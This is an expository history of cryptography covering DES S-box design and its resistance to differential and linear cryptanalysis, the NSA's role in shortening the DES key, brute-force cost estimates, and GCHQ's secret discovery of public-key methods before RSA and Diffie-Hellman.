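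If an attacker activates only one S-box in a round, the input difference must be confined to that S-box's two middle bits, because a change to any other input bit would also activate a neighbour. S-4 ensures that changing either middle bit alone changes at least two output bits. S-5, the rule about the two middle bits that the NSA had confirmed in 1977, ensures the same when both change. P-2 sends the changed output bits to different S-boxes, so the rounds before and after together contain at least two active S-boxes. The attacker could still average one active S-box per round if a pair of S-boxes could pass a single changed bit back and forth, but P-3 prevents that.

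Changing the inputs to only two neighbouring S-boxes cannot make the output difference vanish either. For both outputs to stay the same, S-3 requires a change in the outermost input bit of each S-box on the side where they meet. The two S-boxes share both of these bits, so the right-hand one has a change in its first two input bits and none in its last two. Under S-6, its output must then change.

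The argument fails for three neighbouring S-boxes. The middle one has changes at both ends of its input, so S-6 no longer applies to it, and the difference can vanish in all three at once. The designers could only make this unlikely, which is the purpose of S-8. Under S-7 alone, the chance could have been as high as 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. In DES it is 1/234. Over the six rounds where this must happen, the lower chance multiplies the number of messages the attacker needs by about 2,400.

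### DES with parts changed

Biham and Shamir also attacked altered versions of DES, which is a good way to find out how much each part contributes. Their best results for sixteen rounds include these:

| Version | Chosen messages needed |
|---|---|
| DES as published | 2^47 |
| S-boxes filled in at random | 2^21 |
| S-boxes with random rows, each containing every number from 0 to 15 once | 2^44 to 2^48 |
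| One entry changed in one S-box | 2^33 |
| The original S-boxes in a particular bad order | 2^38 |
| S-boxes with perfectly even difference counts | 2^26 |
| No expansion step | 2^26 |
| No rearrangement by P | 2^19 |

If the DES S-boxes had been chosen at random, as David Kahn had suggested in 1976, an attacker could have broken the cipher with about two million chosen plaintexts.

Changing a single S-box entry can seriously weaken DES. The first row of the first S-box begins 14, 4, 13. If someone changes the 13 to a 14, the inputs 000000 and 000100 give the same output, which violates both S-3 and S-4. A one-bit difference can then vanish in a single S-box with probability 1/32, well above 1/234, and the attack takes about 1/16,000 of the effort.

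Knowing about the attack did not guarantee a good defence against it. After Biham and Shamir published their first results, several researchers proposed S-boxes with perfectly even difference counts, so that no output difference would be more likely than another. But in such an S-box, even an input change confined to the middle bits leaves the output unchanged one time in sixteen. The attacker then needs only one active S-box in every other round, which makes the cipher far weaker than the original. A longer key would also have helped less than one might expect. Some researchers had suggested giving every round its own independent key, for 768 key bits in all, but Biham and Shamir could break that version in at most 2^61 steps.

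The result for random rows complicates the heroic version of the story. Those tables obey S-3 and ignore the other rules, but the best attacks Biham and Shamir found on them need between 2^44 and 2^48 messages, so some of them do as well as DES or slightly better. Better attacks may exist. Most of the protection against this attack therefore seems to come from S-3, which requires each row to contain every number once, and anyone could see that property in the published tables. Rules S-4 to S-8 matter less by this measure, and Biham and Shamir's remark that almost any structural change makes DES much weaker is too strong here.

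The order of the S-boxes is better evidence of what the designers knew. *25 Years of Linear Cryptanalysis* (Matsui, 2018) reports the best chain for each of the 40,320 possible orders of the eight S-boxes. At least 97 percent of the orders give the attacker a more probable fifteen-round chain than the order in DES does. A designer who knew nothing of the attack and chose the order at random would match DES or better it at most about one time in 37. The government published the tables in March 1975, so whoever arranged them must have known about the attack by then. A sceptic can accept this without relying on Coppersmith's memory. The count does not show whether that person worked for IBM or the NSA.

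Coppersmith's account of S-8 is slightly inaccurate, though. He describes the rule as minimising the chance that a difference vanishes in three neighbouring S-boxes, but Matsui points out that DES does not reach the minimum. The best orders of the S-boxes reduce the chance to 1/256, compared with 1/234 in DES. Matsui wonders whether the designers had another rule about the order. Chip layout might explain their choice, since Coppersmith mentions further criteria for ease of implementation but does not list them.

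### From the T attack to the 1994 paper

When IBM's designers built Lucifer, they probably did not know about differential cryptanalysis or had not yet learned to block it. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of Lucifer with at most 24 pairs of ciphertexts, while breaking DES reduced to eight rounds takes thousands of messages.

The first public hint of differential cryptanalysis came in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke the four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, by comparing the encryptions of related messages. Biham and Shamir began their work the same year. At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in another attack on FEAL. Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers, and published their attack on the full DES in 1992. Shortly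 before their book went to press, Coppersmith told them that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974, about sixteen years before Murphy's paper.

Coppersmith had defended the silence by saying that the attack worked against many ciphers, and the academic work supports that claim. Biham and Shamir used it against five ciphers besides DES and against several hash functions. The most striking case is FEAL, which NTT's designers had presented as better than DES in several respects and which, according to Matsui, was the first commercially successful cipher in Japan. The attack broke its eight-round version with 128 chosen messages, again in under two minutes on a personal computer. NTT responded with versions that had more rounds, but Biham and Shamir could break those with up to 31 rounds faster than brute-force search.

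Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret was worthwhile if the aim was to read other people's traffic, but it left FEAL's users with a cipher vulnerable to the attack. NTT's engineers designed FEAL in 1987, thirteen years after IBM learned of the attack, and had no public source that would have warned them.

### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different attack in *Linear cryptanalysis method for DES cipher*. It exploits S-boxes that simple equations approximate too closely. In the fifth S-box of DES, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, compared with about 32 in a well-balanced table. By linking approximations like this one across the rounds, an attacker gets an equation about a few key bits that holds slightly more or less often than half the time. With enough messages, the attacker can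 detect this bias and work out the bits.

S-2 should have prevented this, but it covers output bits only one at a time. In the fifth S-box, each single output bit agrees with any XOR of input bits for between 18 and 46 of the 64 inputs. The larger imbalance, with agreement for only 12 inputs, appears when the four output bits are combined. Coppersmith gives a stronger version of S-2 that covers combinations, and writes that to the best of his recollection it was not among the design criteria. Shamir had pointed out the oddity in the fifth S-box at a conference in 1985, but nobody used it to break the cipher until eight years later.

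Matsui tested the attack on the full DES between July and September 1993, running twelve workstations for 50 days with 2^43 known messages. Two equations gave him 26 bits of the key, and he found the other 30 by trying every possibility. He generated the messages himself, so the experiment did not show that anyone could collect that many from a real target. But linear cryptanalysis has a large practical advantage over the differential attack because it works with any messages the attacker knows. Coppersmith still considered it much harder than trying every key. Later improvements have been modest, and *Conditional Linear Cryptanalysis* (Biham and Perle, 2018) gives a complexity of just under 2^42.

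The order of the S-boxes in DES resists the differential attack well but the linear attack poorly. Matsui (1995) found in *On correlation between the order of S-boxes and the strength of DES* that rearranging them would have strengthened the cipher, and he later found that 85 percent of the orders resist the linear attack better than the one in DES. Many of these would have resisted the differential attack at least as well. A designer who understood both attacks and wanted a strong cipher would have used one of them.

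Matsui thinks the designers did not know about linear cryptanalysis and were unlucky. Another explanation is that the NSA did know. Dillinger (2015), in *An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities*, quotes speculation by Dave Howe, a fellow contributor to a cryptography mailing list. Howe suggested that the agency strengthened DES against the differential attack because IBM already knew the secret and might leak it, but left the cipher open to the linear attack because it believed nobody else knew about that one. This is possible, but the S-boxes give little support to it. About 15 percent of the possible S-box orders are no better than the one in DES, so a designer who was ignorant of linear cryptanalysis would do this badly about one time in seven. The linear attack would also have made a poor backdoor, because it needs about 70 terabytes of messages whose contents the agency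 already knows, all encrypted under one key.

### Rebuilding the S-boxes from the rules

If Coppersmith's rules are the real ones, it should be possible to make new S-boxes from them. *DES S-box Generator*, by De Meyer and Vaudenay, describes a program that does this. The program starts with the 60,834,432 rows that satisfy the rules for a single row, roughly one in 340,000 of the 2.1 × 10^13 possible rows. It keeps about a million that best resist the two attacks, then looks for sets of four that together satisfy the remaining rules. It generates a full set of eight S-boxes in about a minute on an ordinary computer.

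De Meyer and Vaudenay mention the legend that IBM left the design of the S-boxes to the NSA. They think 1970s computers could have generated the S-boxes with a method like theirs. The longest stages take up to about 2^34 steps each, which at a million steps a second is around five hours, or perhaps some days if each step is complicated. This makes it more plausible that IBM designed the S-boxes, though it does not show who did.

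Their S-boxes are also better than the originals. The best thirteen-round differential chain has a probability of about 2^-53 instead of 2^-47, and a linear attack should need thirty to sixty times as many messages. De Meyer and Vaudenay had the benefit of knowing about linear cryptanalysis and added a design rule to resist it, which only one of the eight original S-boxes would satisfy.

The program also shows that the rules allow many S-boxes. De Meyer and Vaudenay estimate that about nine billion satisfy their rules, which are stricter than IBM's. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to dispel the idea of a trap door, and he explains why the designers wanted tables with so much structure. But a saboteur could have followed every rule Coppersmith lists and still had billions of tables to choose from for each S-box. If some of those tables are weak against an unpublished attack, the rules would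 not have excluded them. IBM's preference for small circuits would have left a saboteur far fewer choices, but an outsider would have to repeat the whole selection to confirm that IBM had followed this preference.

The main evidence against a backdoor in the S-boxes is that decades of public attacks have not revealed one. That evidence took time to build. The flaw in the fifth S-box was in print from 1975, but nobody showed publicly how to exploit it until linear cryptanalysis was published eighteen years later. Coppersmith's disclosure also left open whether his team had known of a stronger attack on DES than differential cryptanalysis. When Biham and Shamir asked him, he refused to say, and repeated only that he believed the cipher was still viable.

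## The shortened DES key

The NSA also claimed that a 56-bit key was long enough for DES. Its assurance about the S-boxes held up, but the cipher was eventually broken because the key was too short. According to Thomas Johnson's declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. This reduced the work of a brute-force search to 1/256 of what a 64-bit key would have required, compared with 1/65,536 under the agency's proposal.

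According to Johnson, NSA officials had asked themselves whether a public cipher could be strong enough to stop everything except a massive brute-force attack, yet weak enough to be broken by very sophisticated and expensive methods. Strong S-boxes with a short key fit that aim well, because the S-boxes block the shortcuts that a clever opponent with little money might find, while the short key allows anyone who can afford a big enough machine to try every key.

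### Accounts of the cut

The public learned part of this in April 1978, when the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". The committee added that IBM agreed the length was more than adequate for the commercial uses the company had in mind. It did not mention the 48 bits or the agency's interest in being able to search the keys.

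Landau reports a more mundane explanation from IBM. Its engineers wanted one bit in every byte of the key to serve as a parity bit, which lets the hardware detect copying errors. Eight bytes with one parity bit each leave 56 bits for the key. But 56 is also halfway between 48 and 64, so the number is consistent with a compromise too. The two explanations may both be true if parity gave the two sides an acceptable reason to settle on 56.

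A later NSA account is harder to reconcile with the bargaining over the key. Dickie George, who had served on one of the agency's evaluation teams in the 1970s, spent a year reconstructing the story from the agency's papers and presented it at a conference in 2011. He says in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the agency had to change the S-boxes, which supports Konheim's memory of them, but "didn't see any need to change anything else". Perhaps George meant only the formal evaluation, and the bargaining took place earlier or among other people. He was surprised by how many teams there had been, and their notes did not all agree.

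In January 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, gave the first public speech by any head of the agency. He said that people had accused it of intervening in the development of DES and of "tampering with the standard so as to weaken it cryptographically", and that the allegation was "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in an article for Stanford's alumni magazine, calls this denial misleading, if not incorrect. Inman's defenders could say that "cryptographically" refers to a cipher's structure, which a shorter key does not change. But Inman also denied that the agency had intervened, nine months after the Senate committee had described the intervention. And the short key had been Hellman's main complaint since 1975.

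Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim had been to protect people and companies against everyone except "a country with a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes". Hellman had alleged something close to this in his letter of October 1975.

### A machine with a million chips

In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls, 24 years later, that he was suspicious before he had seen the cipher. In autumn 1974 he heard that Lucifer was about to become a national standard. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a standard it couldn't read, but would be disgraced if anyone caught it endorsing a weak one. When the bureau published the algorithm the following March, he thought he saw how the NSA could avoid both problems: the cipher might be sound, but the number of keys was small enough to search with a great deal of effort. He first estimated that the search would take a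 $650 million machine a week. By the time he and Hellman published their paper in 1977, they had reduced the estimate to $20 million and a day.

Their machine has a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. The attacker needs one block of plaintext and the matching ciphertext. Each chip takes its own share of the keys, enciphers the plaintext under one after another, and stops if the result matches. The chips never need to communicate with each other, so a large machine is hardly more complicated than a small one, and a few broken chips rarely matter, because the right key is unlikely to be in their share. Together the chips test 10^12 keys a second and get through all 2^56 in about 20 hours. On average the key turns up halfway through, after ten. Diffie put the cost at about $5,000 per key, which spreads the price of the machine over 4,000 keys, or some four and a half years of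 continuous running. The same machine would do very differently against other key lengths:

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all | Cost per key found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | Under 5 minutes | $20 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours | $5,000 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 213 days | $1.3 million |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^19 years | $2 × 10^25 |

Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits.

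The 48-bit row fits poorly with Inman's explanation. An attacker willing to wait 20 hours for a 48-bit key would need only about 4,000 of the chips, which would cost about $78,000 plus design costs. Many companies could have afforded that to read a competitor's messages. Either the NSA thought such machines would cost far more than Diffie and Hellman estimated, or it proposed 48 bits expecting to settle on a longer key, or protecting companies from one another mattered less to the agency in 1974 than Inman later remembered.

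### The engineers' estimates

The bureau put the question to engineers from computer and chip companies at its workshop in August 1976. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, records that the bureau's test device would need about 17,000 years to try every key. Bureau officials cited this figure in public, and it reached the Senate committee. But the figure is for a single device. A million of them would take about six days, and a million devices eight times faster would take less than one day. The reassuring and alarming estimates are therefore based on nearly the same calculation, and differ mainly in the number of devices.

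The engineers came up with several designs:

| Machine | Ready by | Cost | Time to try every key | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing supercomputer, modified | 1978 | $9–11 million | 23–91 years | Not estimated |
| Many cards of standard chips | 1979 | $4 million | 9 years | 70% |
| Fast special-purpose processors | 1982 | $13.5 million | 3 months | 60% |
| Superconducting circuits | 1990 | $50 million | 1 day | 10% |
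| A million custom chips | 1990 | $72 million | 1 day | 10–20% |

The last is essentially Diffie and Hellman's machine, with chips at $50 each instead of $10. A Motorola engineer said that an order for a million chips would not be exceptional, but that the price would probably be nearer $100. The engineers also expected the machine to draw 12 megawatts, including cooling, while Diffie had allowed for 0.4. The most important disagreement was over timing. Diffie and Hellman thought current technology was good enough, but the workshop concluded that nobody could have a one-day machine running before 1990.

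Some engineers also had honest objections to a much longer key. Representatives of Collins Radio, which was building DES equipment, said that the algorithm was already close to the limit of what would fit on one chip, and another engineer thought a longer key might delay the standard by a year or two. Diffie replied that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key. Someone else pointed out that the equipment protecting SWIFT, the banks' international payment network, already used a 2,000-bit key. The engineering argument is much stronger against a 128-bit key than against the 64-bit key IBM had started with.

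### From paper designs to a working machine

The most thorough design came from a Canadian telephone company's laboratory. In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1993) specified a chip down to its individual logic gates, using established technology so that the design could not be dismissed as speculation. The chip has separate circuitry for each of the sixteen rounds of DES and works like an assembly line, processing sixteen keys at once and finishing one every clock cycle. It would test 50 million keys a second and cost $10.50, almost exactly the price Diffie and Hellman had assumed for a chip one-fiftieth as fast. A $1 million machine would hold 57,600 of these chips and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Wiener thought three people could develop the machine in ten months for another $500,000, though he had no plans to build one.

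Public searches for DES keys began in 1997, after the organisers of the RSA conference, a cryptography trade show, offered a prize for breaking a DES message. Volunteers using computers across the internet won it in five months, and a similar effort in 1998 took 39 days. Diffie thought this method was good for winning contests but useless for spying, since a spy needs a machine that nobody else can watch. That summer the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built such a machine from custom chips for $250,000. It found a key in 56 hours. In January 1999 the same machine and 100,000 networked PCs found one in 22 hours. NIST withdrew DES as a standard in May 2005.

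Henry McDonald of Bell Labs told the 1976 workshop that computing speed for a given amount of power was rising about tenfold every four years. At that rate, an attacker would need a little under ten years to make up the factor of 256 that the missing eight bits represent. A 64-bit DES might therefore have lasted until about 2008 against an attacker with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's budget, and a 48-bit one would have fallen around 1988. Richer attackers would have broken either one sooner. Wiener calculated that a $10 million machine built to his 1993 design would find a 64-bit key in 3.7 days on average, so IBM's original key would not have kept out a determined government for very long either.

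### How the forecast of five to ten years held up

The Senate committee had reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years, which meant until at least 1983 to 1988. The first public recovery of a key by brute force came in 1997, nine years after the end of that range, so the defenders were right by this standard. IBM's view that the key was adequate for commercial use also looks reasonable for the period it had in mind.

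The critics expected the cost of finding a DES key to fall faster than it did. Diffie and Hellman thought it would drop to perhaps $50 within ten years. Even in 1993, Wiener's machine, run for the same four and a half years as theirs, would have found keys at about $90 each.

George told the 2011 conference that the evaluators never expected DES to last as long as it did, and so made no provision for lengthening the key. The bureau promised to review the standard every five years. In 1987 the NSA proposed a more sophisticated algorithm, but the banks had spent a good deal on DES equipment and asked the agency to leave DES in place. DES's users are therefore partly responsible for its staying in use too long.

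But the record covers only the searches that people announced. An intelligence agency that built a machine in the 1980s would have kept it secret, so the public dates don't show when DES stopped being safe from governments. The forecast is also of little use for messages that must stay secret for a long time, because an eavesdropper could record a DES message in 1980 and read it in 1998, when the hardware was available. This hardly matters for a cash machine's permission to pay out, which is worthless within minutes, but it matters a lot for a medical record.

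### A claim that outsiders could check

Anyone could check the claim about the key by multiplying published numbers. The government had printed the key length in the Federal Register, chip makers knew what chips cost and how fast they ran, and the engineers didn't need to know how to break a cipher. Their disagreements were also too small to decide whether DES needed another eight bits, let alone another 72. The workshop's million-chip machine cost 3.6 times as much as Diffie and Hellman's, which is less than the fourfold increase in search cost from adding two bits to a key.

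Secret knowledge could not have made the short key any safer, either. Brute force works against any cipher, so the effort needed to search every key is an upper limit on the protection DES could give, and anything the NSA knew about breaking ciphers could only have lowered it. The agency might have had private grounds for thinking that no likely enemy would build the machine for such a search, but that is a judgement about enemies, and a bank could reasonably have asked to hear it. The S-boxes, by contrast, were good because of the secret knowledge behind their design, and an outsider without it had no comparable calculation to make.

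Trusting the NSA was justified for the S-boxes but not for the key. Someone who trusted it on everything would have accepted a key that governments could search, while someone who distrusted it on everything might have replaced the S-boxes with random ones, making the cipher far weaker. Rejecting DES altogether was not obviously safer, because the makers of competing products kept their algorithms secret, and Herbert Bright, a consultant at the 1976 workshop, described those products as "snake oil".

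The better course was to keep the S-boxes and lengthen the key, which users could do without the agency's permission by running DES more than once. Running it twice gives less security than the combined 112-bit key suggests, although the National Bureau of Standards (1977) recorded the view at its second workshop that two DES chips in series would meet every security requirement. An attacker with a known message can encipher it under all 2^56 possible first keys, decipher the ciphertext under all 2^56 possible second keys, and look for a result that appears on both lists. Landau points out that this takes little longer than breaking DES once, although the attacker has to store about 7 × 10^16 results, which nobody could have done in the 1970s. Triple DES, which enciphers, deciphers and enciphers again under separate keys, defeats this attack without changing the S-boxes, and Wiener recommended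 it in 1993 as a fairly painless repair.

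## Public-key cryptography at GCHQ before 1976

By the 1960s, delivering cryptographic keys to their users was an enormous expense. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending vetted dispatch riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, and American custodians boarding ships to collect stacks of key cards and paper tape. The British armed forces expected the problem to get worse, because radios were becoming small and cheap enough for every soldier to carry one, and each would need keys. According to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, an extract from Singh's *The Code Book* (1999), the military asked James Ellis at the beginning of 1969 to look into the problem. Ellis worked for CESG, the part of GCHQ that protected British communications, and had a reputation for reading every journal he could find and throwing nothing away.

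Cryptographers took it for granted, wrongly, that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret. If the recipient and an eavesdropper receive the same signal and know the same things, either can read whatever the other can, so the recipient must know something extra. The mistake was to assume that the sender must know it too, which seemed obvious because the sender had to make use of it.

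### A noisy telephone line

Ellis found a counterexample in a Bell Telephone Laboratories report from October 1944, by an author he could not identify. It described a way to keep speech private on a short telephone wire. While one person talks, the listener feeds loud random noise into the line. Anyone tapping the wire hears mostly noise, but the listener knows exactly what the noise was, so he can subtract it and hear the speech. The speaker needs no key and never learns what the noise was.

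Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, pointed out that an eavesdropper would gain nothing by connecting an identical receiver at the same point on the line. Adding more noise would only ruin the message for the real recipient and reveal the eavesdropper's presence. The recipient has the advantage because they take part in the encipherment.

The telephone scheme isn't secure, as Ellis acknowledged in a second report that year. Someone who can measure both the voltage and the current on the wire can break it. It was therefore a weaker disproof than he implied by calling it the major step in his argument, but he learned from it what to look for.

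### Three look-up tables

Ellis then asked whether ordinary digital encipherment could do the same. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, he recalls that the question came to him in bed one night and that the proof took only a few minutes.

Ellis's proof treats a cipher machine as a look-up table, since a large enough table listing the output for every input could replace any such machine. His system uses three tables, and the eavesdropper may have copies of all of them. M1 turns a key k into a number x. M2 turns x and a message p into ciphertext z. M3 turns k and z back into p.

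Here is a made-up version with three keys and three messages. M1 turns the keys 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 3 and 1. M2 gives the ciphertext:

| Message p | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

M3 gives the message back:

| Ciphertext z | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

To send message 1, the two sides do this:

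1. The recipient picks a key at random, say k = 2, finds x = 3 in M1, and sends the 3 openly.
2. The sender looks up message 1 under x = 3 in M2, finds 2, and sends that openly too.
3. The recipient looks up ciphertext 2 under k = 2 in M3 and finds message 1.

The scheme works because whoever makes the tables fills each column of M3 with the inverse of the matching column of M2. Key 2 is paired with x = 3, so the k = 2 column of M3 undoes the x = 3 column of M2.

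In the toy version, an eavesdropper who has seen the 3 and the 2 can find the message by running down the x = 3 column of M2 until they reach the 2. But Ellis imagined tables for messages of 100 bits, or about 20 letters, where that column would have 2^100 entries in random order. Working backwards from x to k through an M1 of the same length would be just as slow. The system's strength is therefore limited by the number of messages or the number of keys, whichever is smaller. No system of this kind can do better, because an eavesdropper can always encipher every possible message by the public method and see which one matches. For the same reason, Ellis warned that senders would have to pad stereotyped messages with random material.

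M2 would need 2^200 entries, so nobody could ever build it. Ellis claimed only to have proved an existence theorem. It meant that nobody could prove non-secret encryption impossible in principle, though it might still turn out to be impossibly large or expensive. GCHQ needed short formulas that behaved like the tables. Good versions of M1 and M2 were easy to find separately, because any decent cipher machine scrambles its input beyond recovery. M3 was difficult because M2 had to be practically irreversible for someone who knew x, yet easy to reverse for someone who knew the k behind it. Ellis wrote that his attempts had "seemed tantalisingly near to success at times".

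### Cocks and the two primes

Ellis admitted that his number theory was weak, and for more than three years other people at GCHQ did no better. In September 1973, the agency hired Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory at Cambridge. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's idea as a curiosity. Cocks told Singh that he found a solution in no more than half an hour. He suggests in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it helped not to realise how many people had already failed.

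*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 20 November 1973) sets out the method in only a few lines. The method uses remainders, and "mod 35" means the remainder after dividing by 35.

1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, P and Q, such that P does not divide Q − 1 and Q does not divide P − 1. The recipient multiplies them and sends the product N.
2. The sender writes the message as a number C smaller than N, works out D = C^N mod N, and sends D.
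3. The recipient finds a number P′ for which P × P′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by Q − 1, and a number Q′ for which Q × Q′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by P − 1. Then D^P′ mod Q and D^Q′ mod P are the remainders of C on division by Q and by P, and together they determine C.

If P = 5 and Q = 7, then N = 35. To send the message 3, the sender works out 3^35 mod 35, which is 12. The recipient needs P′ = 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 is one more than a multiple of 6, and Q′ = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 is one more than a multiple of 4. Then 12^5 mod 7 is 3, and 12^3 mod 5 is also 3. The only number below 35 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by both 7 and 5 is 3, which is the message.

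This follows from a theorem of Fermat's. Raising a number to the 7th power doesn't change its remainder when divided by 7, and neither does adding 6 to an exponent. The ciphertext 3^35 equals (3^5)^7, so it has the same remainder as 3^5. Raising that to the 5th power gives 3^25, which has the same remainder as 3 because 25 = 1 + 4 × 6.

An eavesdropper who could factor N into P and Q could do all this too. Factoring 35 is trivial, but Cocks estimated that factoring a large N would take about N^(1/4) steps, multiplied by a much smaller number. For a 400-bit N, that is about 2^100 steps, while he estimated that enciphering would take roughly the square or cube of the length of N, or at most about 64 million steps. His estimate for factoring was too high. Mathematicians have since found much faster methods, and a 400-bit N is no longer secure. The scheme fits Ellis's tables exactly. The key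 k is the pair of primes, x is their product, and M1 is multiplication.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published nearly the same method in April 1977, and it became known as RSA after their initials. Cocks's sender always raises the message to the power N, while the RSA recipient may choose another public exponent, e. The RSA recipient also deciphers in one step, using a secret exponent d chosen so that d × e leaves remainder 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). In the example, (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 24. If e is 35, as in Cocks's method, d can be 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 = 16 × 24 + 1. Deciphering then gives 12^11 mod 35 = 3.

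Cocks's method is therefore RSA with e = N. Being able to choose a small e saves a lot of work, because raising a message to a 1,000-bit power takes about a thousand squarings and hundreds of other multiplications, while cubing it takes two multiplications. Cocks warns in his 2008 lecture slides, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, that small exponents have led to several attacks. His way of deciphering, which uses P and Q separately, was more efficient than RSA's, and RSA users later adopted it.

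### Williamson's two schemes

Malcolm Williamson had been at school with Cocks and joined GCHQ soon after him. When Cocks explained the method, Williamson didn't believe it worked. He told Singh that he took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a flaw. He didn't find one, but he came up with another method.

Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, dated 21 January 1974, describes a method that works like posting a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it. The recipient adds a second padlock and posts it back. The sender removes the first padlock and posts the box again, and the recipient removes the second. Neither needs the other's key. Most ciphers can't be used this way, because their layers of encryption must be removed in the reverse of the order in which they were added. Williamson's method encrypts by raising the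 message to a power in a finite field, and these layers can be removed in any order.

He described the scheme in terms of shift registers, components of the cipher machines of the day, but Ellis later restated it with ordinary numbers. Suppose both sides work with remainders after division by 23, the message is 2, the sender's secret exponent is 3 and the recipient's is 5.

| Step | Calculation | Number sent |
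|---|---|---|
| Sender locks | 2^3 mod 23 | 8 |
| Recipient locks | 8^5 mod 23 | 16 |
| Sender unlocks | 16^15 mod 23 | 9 |
| Recipient unlocks | 9^9 mod 23 = 2 | Nothing |

The exponent 15 undoes 3, and 9 undoes 5, because 3 × 15 and 5 × 9 both equal 45, which is one more than a multiple of 22. The drawback is that the two sides must transmit three bits for every bit of the message.

Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August, has the two sides agree on a key instead of sending a message. Both know a base and a modulus, say 5 and 23, which an eavesdropper may also know. One side secretly picks 7 and sends 5^7 mod 23, which is 17. The other secretly picks 3 and sends 5^3 mod 23, which is 10. The first then computes 10^7 mod 23 and the second computes 17^3 mod 23. Both get 14, because both calculations equal 5^21 mod 23, and they can use 14 as the key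 to an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and 10 would have to recover one of the exponents or find the key some other way. Recovering an exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, and for large numbers nobody has published an efficient way to do it on an ordinary computer.

Diffie and Hellman published this method in November 1976, and it became known as Diffie-Hellman key exchange. According to Ellis, the two versions are identical except that Diffie and Hellman required the modulus to be prime.

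### What GCHQ did with the discovery

Ellis's report went to the chief mathematician and to reviewers. Their comments remained classified, but Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis's, paraphrased them for Singh from papers he kept hidden behind the lid of his briefcase. The reviewers agreed that Ellis was right and were impressed by his ingenuity, but couldn't think how to use the idea. Cocks's slides mention several studies by mathematicians and engineers between 1970 and 1973, none of them useful.

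Once GCHQ had working methods, the engineers preferred Williamson's, but the hardware of the day was too slow. Williamson estimated in 1976 that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, which is about five bits a second, though he wrote 2.5. He thought special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph. Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ considered the cost very seriously and correctly decided it was too high, since the whole purpose had been to save money on delivering keys.

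These methods also did not authenticate the recipient, so they protected a message only from someone who just listened. An enemy who could cut into the line could pose as the recipient, send their own N, read the message that came back, and encipher it again for the real recipient, who would notice nothing. Ellis had remarked in 1970 that an interceptor would have to pose as the recipient, and he seems to have found this reassuring. In December 1977 he wrote that many people feared spoofing would make non-secret encryption untenable. This was a serious objection for an army, because when a courier has delivered the key, the sender at least knows who should be holding the other copy.

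Williamson had come to doubt the whole theory, and he opened his 1976 note by admitting that this put him in "an embarrassing position". He had no proof that his method was secure. He knew that nobody had such a proof for GCHQ's ordinary ciphers either, but those had a record of surviving attack. He asked for help from someone who knew more number theory, and regretted that he couldn't follow the recent literature on the difficulty of computing functions. Campbell observes in the 1999 article *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that an academic in the same position could have asked anyone in the world.

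GCHQ's managers agreed at first that they could not patent the methods. A patent would have made the methods public, and in the early 1970s it was far from clear that mathematics could be patented. When Diffie and Hellman applied for an American patent, Williamson wanted to block it by going public, but his superiors overruled him. The agency shared Cocks's idea with its intelligence allies but did not use it.

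### Rediscovery in public, 1976 to 1977

Diffie and Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a computer conference in June 1976. They had neither a working method nor a proof that one could exist. According to Cocks's slides, Ellis remarked that they were where he had started in 1969. In July Ellis wrote a classified paper about their work. Bomgardner reports in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, that Ellis thought the two had little idea how to find a method, but they found one within about a month.

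| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Key exchange with exponents | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Digital signatures | No claim | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
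| Knapsack encryption | No claim | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

Williamson's paper is only three months older than Diffie and Hellman's. Cocks dates the idea to autumn 1974 in his slides, and Ellis says Williamson wrote it up long after he thought of it, so the claim that Williamson had a two-year lead relies on his colleagues' memories.

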